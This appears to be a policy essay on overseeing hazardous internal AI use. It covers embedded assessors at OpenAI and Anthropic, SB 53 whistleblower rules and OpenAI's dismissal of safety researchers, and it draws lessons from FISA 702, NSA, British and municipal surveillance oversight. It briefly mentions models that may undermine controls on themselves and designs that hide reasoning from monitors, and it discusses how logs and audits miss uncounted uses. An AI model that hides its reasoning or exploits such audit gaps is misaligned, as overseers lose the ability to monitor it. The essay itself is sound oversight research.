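On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to look for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

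| Assessor and host | Staff and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | 2 people, three weeks | Broad summary; redactions not disclosed |
| METR at Anthropic, October | 6 people, ongoing | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | 6 people, four months | Public reports that can explain the limits on its work |
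| Transluce at OpenAI, November | A team on site for six weeks | Findings for the company and the public |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give assessors employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these agreements fall short of that pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. This may well be true, since the accord demands little.

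Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company. But the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. A firm that profits when customers adopt Claude has a reason to evaluate Anthropic leniently, even if it owns no shares.

The ban on seeing model designs also matters because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes its behaviour harder to monitor. An assessor can test how much of a finished model's reasoning is unwritten, but can't warn anyone about a design it isn't allowed to see.

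### Whom SB 53 protects

The administrator who noticed the gap in the log may be the only person outside the head of security's circle who knows about it. SB 53 imposes reporting duties on developers and also protects some employees who speak up.

A developer can't punish these employees for reporting a concern, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

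Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors and officers at least every three months, excluding any director or officer accused in a report. The board could therefore learn about the exemption even if the chief executive and head of security wanted to hide it.

However, the retaliation rules cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An administrator who only keeps the log's servers running might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Contractors fall outside the definition, so the law wouldn't protect the people who rated answers from Anthropic's models with the biological filters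 off. It also wouldn't protect a METR employee working in Anthropic's offices.

The subject of the complaint also matters. If the chief executive used the model to investigate a critic's past, that wouldn't threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The administrator's best argument would be that the company had broken its framework's promise to log every session.

California's general whistleblower law still protects employees whom SB 53 leaves out if they tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. People outside the safety staff who see a serious but legal danger have the least protection.

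A better law would protect anyone who works on a developer's systems, including contractors and outside assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends protecting assessors from retaliation by their own organisation too, which may not want to lose its access to the developer.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

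On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source and suspected the three researchers of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a former chief scientist at Redwood Research who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

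OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in a public letter. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

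The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

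Balesni had written a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the company's objection is hard to understand. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

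OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they had not seen the evidence either. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but it should also be able to tell that person in writing what they did. The researchers say OpenAI never did so.

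Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, since METR is among the four assessors OpenAI signed in November. Korbak also says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Assessors rely on staff to tell them where to look, so their work would suffer if staff believed, even mistakenly, that such conversations were dangerous.

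SB 53 might protect part of what the researchers did. They probably count as safety staff, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. But the law doesn't protect messages to METR or Redwood, because neither is a public authority. An employee whose job is to talk to an assessor could therefore be fired for doing so and have no claim under this part of the law.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. The rules should name the approved channels and the off-limits subjects, and someone outside management should investigate any alleged breach. An approved channel that keeps its messages would give both sides evidence in a dispute like this one. However, an employee who wants to report the head of security won't use a channel the security team can read. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with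 staff, and those conversations should stay out of the company's records.

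## Civilian oversight of surveillance tools compared with company oversight

Governments have spent decades trying to control employees who have secret access to powerful tools. For example, a police officer can look up where a stranger has driven, and an intelligence analyst can read a stranger's email. Under civilian oversight, courts, legislatures, commissioners or public boards outside the agency control how its staff use such powers. These systems have often failed publicly, and AI companies can learn from those failures which controls are worth copying.

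### Searches about Americans under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies target foreigners outside the United States and obtain their calls, emails and messages from American communications companies without a warrant for each person. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also incidentally collect messages from Americans who were in touch with those targets, and FBI staff can search their share of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address.

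These searches are much like hazardous use inside an AI company. In both cases, a vetted employee has a legitimate reason to use the system, and someone else has to make sure that each use fits that reason.

An FBI employee who wants to search for an American must first mark the search as about an American and write down the facts that make it likely to find foreign intelligence. An FBI lawyer must then approve the search, except in some emergencies. Searches about politicians, candidates or journalists also need the deputy director's approval. Approval lasts at most 180 days. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division later review the search and report any violation to Congress and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

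The Chief Justice selects the court's 11 federal judges. Once a year they review the agencies' procedures and how well staff followed them, and they can limit or end the surveillance. They don't approve individual targets or searches. In February 2025 the court refused a new programme on drug trafficking because the rules protecting Americans were too loose. It approved the programme in April, after the government tightened the rules.

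### How the FBI's searches fell

The court's biggest dispute with the FBI began in 2018, when it ruled that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the FBI then began requiring a written reason for each search about an American but let staff pick one from a menu, and that auditors were still finding serious violations in 2020 and 2021. Staff had searched for people arrested at protests, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

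The FBI searched for the donors in a batch job, which runs many searches under a single justification. Other violations were accidental. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing.

The FBI changed several things at about the same time:

| Year to 30 November | FBI searches about Americans | Main changes that year |
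|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | FBI announces an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batches; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director approves searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated mistakes; lawyers approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval for every search about an American |
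| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI starts recording some uses of a filter as searches |

The 2021 figure is unusually high because of one investigation into foreign hackers targeting American infrastructure, but searches still fell by 86% from 2020 to 2022. Much of that fall followed the new default setting and the rule on batches. For an AI company, this suggests keeping hazardous capabilities off until someone deliberately switches them on, and paying special attention to any approval that covers many uses.

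The menu of reasons was much less useful. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text. At first, staff could search without giving a reason, but had to give one before opening the results. Some found ways around this requirement, so in 2023 the FBI made staff write the reason before searching.

Fewer searches can also mean that staff are avoiding work they should do. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they worried about missing threats because of the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment. Some had heard colleagues talk about "FISA jail", but none of the staff who ran searches said they had held back themselves. The staff of the federal privacy board later raised the same worry, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

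An AI company could discourage valuable safety tests in the same way. It should treat a typing mistake differently from an attempt to get around the rules, and give staff a practice system like the one many FBI witnesses wanted.

### What the audits found

In the year after the 2024 law took effect, the Justice Department reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had marked as being about Americans. It found violations in 127 of them, so 98.6% complied. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal test, 37 failed because of typing errors, 13 because the user had searched too broadly, and 18 because the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Most of the remaining violations were searches without the required approval, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months of the new rule.

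This is a great improvement. By the same test, about 9.4% of the searches that auditors reviewed in 2021 were improper.

However, the full review covers only searches that the user marked correctly. Auditors also checked 10,667 searches that staff at 18 field offices and one headquarters division had marked as not being about Americans. They found 64 that were about Americans, and staff had run most of those without the lawyer's approval. An AI company that reviews every session marked as hazardous should therefore also sample the sessions that staff have marked as ordinary.

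The inspector general found two further weaknesses. The FBI keeps no record of requests that the deputy director refuses, so nobody could check what kinds of search he had turned down. The FBI's internal audit office had three full-time employees and three contractors for national security work, with more than a dozen positions vacant. In 2025 the FBI eliminated the post of the office's head and moved the office into another division. This makes the Justice Department's separate review more important, because the FBI can't shrink it.

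Audits are also better than relying on staff to report themselves. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined a different FBI power, the assessments that agents can open before a full investigation (GAO, 2026). The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments and acknowledges that this probably misses some violations.

### The searches nobody counted

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers noticed a feature in the FBI's main search system that let users narrow their results to messages involving a particular person. Using this filter on an American amounted to a new search about that person, but the system did not require a reason or an approval. It also kept no record of the filter's use, so the lawyers could not check how staff had used it.

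The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record each use as a search. The lawyers had no access to the system and found such problems by watching FBI staff work. An outside assessor at an AI company should also watch staff work, because a log can't reveal a type of use that its designers didn't think to record.

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued a ruling that is still secret. According to press reports cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the judges objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons and records. The court reportedly ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of surveillance. The Justice Department appealed. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator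 who has read the ruling, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses".

Eight days after the ruling, the government published a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which put the FBI's compliance at 98.9% and stated that auditors reviewed all of the FBI's searches about Americans. That rate covers only searches the FBI had identified as being about Americans. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the audits and the published yearly count both left out searches made through filters. The public can't tell how many of these searches there were.

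An AI company could report near-perfect compliance for the same reason. If its software doesn't count running a helpful-only model on a research cluster as a hazardous use, those sessions can't lower the compliance rate.

The government was legally required to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions by 13 September, but it published neither. Senators from both parties had asked for the ruling earlier so they could read it before voting on the law's renewal (letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, Office of Senator Wyden).

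### An expired law that still works

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress first extended it to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026)) and then by another 45 days. It lapsed on 12 June.

Surveillance has continued because the law allows it until the court's yearly authorisation ends on 17 March 2027. Communications companies must still hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports.

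The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant before searching collected messages for information about an American. Supporters argue that the Constitution requires one. Intelligence officials reply that a warrant rule would slow urgent work and the government already holds the messages lawfully. In April the House passed a renewal without a warrant rule. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) lists the bill's milder reforms, including a written justification to the intelligence director's office for each search and up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. The Senate voted not to take up the bill.

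Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats want to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress meets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Congress had settled neither the renewal nor the warrant question.

An expiry date forces lawmakers to review a power, and most of the FBI reforms of 2024 came with a renewal. But the date gives lawmakers less leverage if the power continues for nine months after the law expires.

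### Personal misuse at the NSA

The FBI's violations were mostly careless or overzealous police work. At the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, some staff spied for personal reasons. In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NSA inspector general George Ellard described 12 confirmed cases since 2003.

In one case, a member of the military searched six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. A routine audit caught him four days later. He lost rank and part of his pay.

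Another employee listened to the calls of foreign women between 1998 and 2003. The NSA found out because one of the women, who was in a relationship with him and worked for the US government, told a colleague that she suspected him. A third employee reported herself for using the agency's systems to collect calls on a foreign number. She had found the unfamiliar number in her husband's phone and suspected an affair.

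Several others confessed, some during lie-detector tests. Several of the 12 resigned before the agency could discipline them. The NSA referred some of the cases to the Justice Department, but no prosecution is publicly known.

Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency, but nobody knows how many others there were. Many of the known cases came to light through confessions, which suggests that the audits missed some. The four-day case was easy to catch because a new user had searched for an American's addresses that had no connection to his work. The man who spied on foreign women was harder to spot because his job was to listen to foreigners.

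A security team that uses a model to look for leakers at an AI company would be in a similar position. Reading staff messages is the team's job, so a member's search about a former partner could look like ordinary work. The reviewer would need to know which investigation each search belonged to, and someone outside the team should be able to confirm that the investigation exists.

### Britain's minister and judge

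Britain requires outside approval before its most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must decide that a warrant to intercept someone's communications is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, then reviews the decision. If the judge refuses, the agency can't go ahead unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, overrules the refusal. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days and can cancel it.

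The prime minister appoints the Commissioner for three years, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister. Removing the Commissioner takes a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. This makes the Commissioner much harder to dismiss than an auditor whom a company hires each year.

The Commissioner's inspectors visit more than 600 public bodies, from MI5, the domestic security service, to local councils. Staff at those bodies must give the inspectors any information they need. The bodies must also report certain errors, such as getting the wrong person's phone records. The Commissioner must tell a person about an error that caused them significant harm if doing so is in the public interest. The Commissioner publishes a yearly report with figures on warrants and errors.

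People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation. In December 2024 it ruled that police had spied unlawfully on two journalists from Northern Ireland while looking for their source, and ordered the Police Service of Northern Ireland to pay each £4,000. The case resembles OpenAI's reported search for leakers, but a company's employees have no such tribunal.

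A judge's approval of a warrant depends on what the applicant reveals. In 2019 MI5 admitted serious problems with how it stored and deleted people's data. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had been breaking the rules since late 2014 and had failed to tell the ministers and judges who approved its warrants. Some warrants were therefore unlawful, but the tribunal declined to cancel them because of the risk to national security.

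The judges had assumed for years that the safeguards described to them existed. To avoid the same mistake, an approver at an AI company should ask for recent test results from the sandbox and the log, and inspectors should check both independently of the team that runs them.

### City surveillance ordinances

More than 20 American cities and counties require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police use it. Santa Clara County in California passed the first of these ordinances in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco followed. A typical ordinance has four stages.

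The police department first writes an impact report on what the technology does, what it costs and how it might affect people's rights. It also proposes a use policy that sets out who may use the tool, for what purposes, and how long to keep the data. The council then holds a public meeting and votes. Afterward, the department reports each year on how it used the tool, including any violations. In Oakland, a commission of residents reviews the documents before the council does.

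Council approval controls which surveillance tools an agency may have. Stix and colleagues propose a similar control for AI companies, in which a board decides whether to make a model available internally. Council approval doesn't cover individual uses, so once a council has approved a camera network, an officer can usually search it without asking anyone.

The limited research on compliance mostly examines whether departments file adequate documents. In a 2019 paper in *Big Data & Society*, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and compared it with those of five other cities. They found notable cases in which government employees had not recognised that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms or machine learning. If a department's report leaves out a risk for this reason, the council can't weigh it. AI developers know their own models far better, but they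 too might describe a tool by its purpose, such as "internal search", without saying what else it can do.

The workload can also overwhelm the reviewers. San Diego passed a broad ordinance in 2022 that covered tools already in use, then had to postpone the deadline for reviewing them. Lawmakers or voters can weaken the rules too. In March 2024, San Francisco voters let the police try out new surveillance technology for a year before the city's legislature approves a policy for it.

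These ordinances give residents a public document to hold the police to, and some let residents sue over violations. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ordinances reduce misuse.

### What licence-plate search logs exposed

Licence-plate cameras provide the best evidence of what happens when outsiders can read a log of use. Flock Safety, which runs one of the largest American networks, lets police departments search each other's cameras. Officers enter a reason for each search. A department can see a log of other agencies' searches of its cameras, so a public-records request to one small town can reveal searches by police across the country.

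In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used a log from Danville, Illinois, to show that local police had run thousands of immigration-related searches, some for federal agents. Federal immigration authorities had no contract for the system at the time. The site also found that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. Records that emerged later showed that the office had also opened a death investigation and discussed charging her.

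In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies. It found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected to protests.

The police departments' own audits uncovered none of these uses. Reporters and activists had time to read the logs, and their ideas about what counted as misuse differed from the departments'. Many officers had written their reasons openly, presumably because they thought the searches were allowed.

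Officers who know they are breaking the rules don't log their real reasons for a search. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked his former girlfriend and her new partner with more than 200 searches and logged police reasons for them. Each reason looked normal on its own, but the same two vehicles kept appearing. Many other entries in the released logs contain only a word such as "investigation", which neither an honest reviewer nor a reporter can check.

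A case number is better than a vague reason because a reviewer can look up the case. Similarly, an approval number lets a reviewer look up the approval for an AI session. An AI company's software should look for repeated targets as well as suspicious words.

In response to the exposure, Flock blocked its national search from accessing cameras in several states whose laws restrict such sharing, including Illinois and California. It also added a menu of offence types. A menu makes searches easier to count, but the FBI's experience suggests it may also reveal less about why an officer ran the search.

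Outsiders may find it harder to repeat these investigations because Flock reportedly began removing some details from the logs that departments receive about other agencies' searches. Police can reasonably argue that a released log can reveal whom they are investigating. But without plates or users in the log, outsiders can't spot someone who searches for the same car 200 times. One solution is to replace each name and plate with a code that stays the same throughout the log, and let an independent auditor look up the real ones.

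### How company oversight compares

| | Section 702 | Britain | City ordinances | AI companies in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises use? | Court approves yearly procedures; FBI lawyers approve searches about Americans | Minister and judge approve the most intrusive warrants | Council approves the tool; police decide on each use | The company |
| Who appoints the overseer? | Chief Justice selects the judges | Prime minister, on the advice of judges and the justice minister | Voters elect the council; some cities add a commission | Usually the company |
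| Can the overseer compel records? | Yes, but the court depends on what agencies find and report | Yes | Varies; residents can use public-records laws | Assessors see what the company agrees to; Illinois auditors get more from 2028 |
| Public statistics | Yearly counts required by law | Yearly report on warrants and errors | Yearly report on each tool | Voluntary and incomplete |
| Remedies for people harmed | Few in practice | Tribunal can award compensation | Residents can sue in some cities | Ordinary lawsuits, if victims learn what happened |
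| Sanctions | Loss of access, discipline; court can restrict the programme | Cancelled warrants; prison for some offences | Court orders, discipline | Dismissal; state fines for breaking AI laws |

The biggest difference between AI companies and the public systems is who appoints the overseer. Even under the White House accord, the company chooses its own auditor, and its directors answer to shareholders.

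The public systems offer weaker remedies than the table suggests. People rarely learn that the government has searched for them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. By contrast, people at a company hacked by an AI model at least know about the break-in, though they may not know who was responsible.

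### Where the analogy breaks down

A surveillance search usually has an identifiable target. The FBI's auditors can ask why an employee searched for a particular American, and British authorities can notify someone harmed by an error. But if an AI researcher develops an attack on an open-source library, the eventual victim might be any of thousands of organisations, so nobody can know in advance which one to notify.

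Some internal uses of AI have an identifiable target. A company may use a model to search employees' messages, investigate a critic or test a bank's website. Surveillance rules fit these uses well. A company could require a specific reason for targeting that person or organisation, and tell them afterwards if the use was improper.

The harm from a search can also be easier to limit than the harm from a model's output. Searching adds nothing to what the government has already collected, and an agency can delete results or recall a report. A model can create a new weapon, and deleting the file won't help once someone has copied it. This is a reason to be stricter with AI and to rely more on prior approval than on later audits.

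The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not a private company that runs its own model on its own computers. In 2018, the surveillance court cited it in rejecting the FBI's procedures. The amendment may also protect the company from government inspectors. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. Courts allow more inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun sales and mining. It is unclear whether AI development would count, so a law that gives inspectors access to logs should let companies challenge a demand quickly before a judge.

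One advantage of overseeing a private AI company is that the regulator has no conflict of interest in deciding whether to publish the problems it finds, unless the government also uses the company's models for secret work. The US government has that conflict when it decides whether to publish rulings about its own surveillance, and so far it has kept the March ruling secret.

The number of uses is only a partial obstacle to human review. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for 2025, or about 20 a day, and nearly all of them needed a lawyer's approval. The invented company in the specimen summary received 800 requests in a quarter, or 3,200 a year. It could have people review each request, but not each of the 90,000 sessions that followed. An AI session is also much longer than a search, and an agent can depart from the approved purpose partway through.

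### What a company could copy now

A company could adopt the FBI's best reforms without anyone's permission. It could keep helpful-only models off by default, require staff to explain in their own words why they need one, and suspend the access of anyone who breaks the rules until someone investigates. It could also log the requests it refuses, which the FBI fails to do.

A company that publishes counts of hazardous uses should keep them comparable from year to year, recalculating earlier counts if it changes its definition of a hazardous session. When the FBI started removing duplicate searches in its 2022 figures, the government recalculated the figures for the two previous years. The first published figure for 2021 had been as high as 3.4 million.

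Britain's double-approval system would suit the few most dangerous uses, such as biological work with a helpful-only model. An executive could take the minister's role and decide whether the work is worth the risk, and an outside expert could review that decision. The expert would need the power to refuse approval and to inspect the laboratory or sandbox instead of relying on a description.

The company could also write an impact report and a use policy for each new internal model, as the cities do for surveillance tools, and show both to employees before it grants access. Employees may notice a use that the documents leave out. The company shouldn't publish its session logs, as some police departments have done with theirs, but it could give independent researchers a coded version without the contents. The licence-plate cases suggest that these researchers would find things the company was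 not looking for.

### What needs a law

A company can promise to accept an outside overseer, but its executives can usually end the arrangement. Only a law can give the overseer the power to demand records from a company that no longer wants to share them, or protect the overseer from dismissal as Britain protects its Commissioner. The law also has to require companies to report violations to the overseer, including those that caused no harm. The Justice Department reports even typing errors to the surveillance court, while most of California's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm.

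Legislators could also borrow the surveillance court's yearly review. A regulator would examine a developer's violations from the past year before approving its procedures for hazardous internal use for the next 12 months. Officials would not have to judge each session, and the company would have a strong reason to fix problems before the next review. But the regulator would need milder penalties than a complete ban. The surveillance court has found serious problems several times and still let the programme continue, probably in part because stopping it would have been drastic.

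People outside the company also need a law to have a remedy. The law could require the company to notify anyone whose systems its models entered or whom its staff improperly investigated. It could also let those people seek compensation without having to prove what happened from records that only the company holds. Criminal penalties for deliberate misuse would matter most for insiders who resign before the company can discipline them, as several did at the NSA.

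The secret ruling of March 2026 shows that a legal duty to publish is not enough if nothing happens when the government misses the deadline. An AI law could instead make publication of the regulator's findings automatic after, say, 90 days. A judge could delay specific passages, but the company would have to explain why publishing each one would be dangerous.
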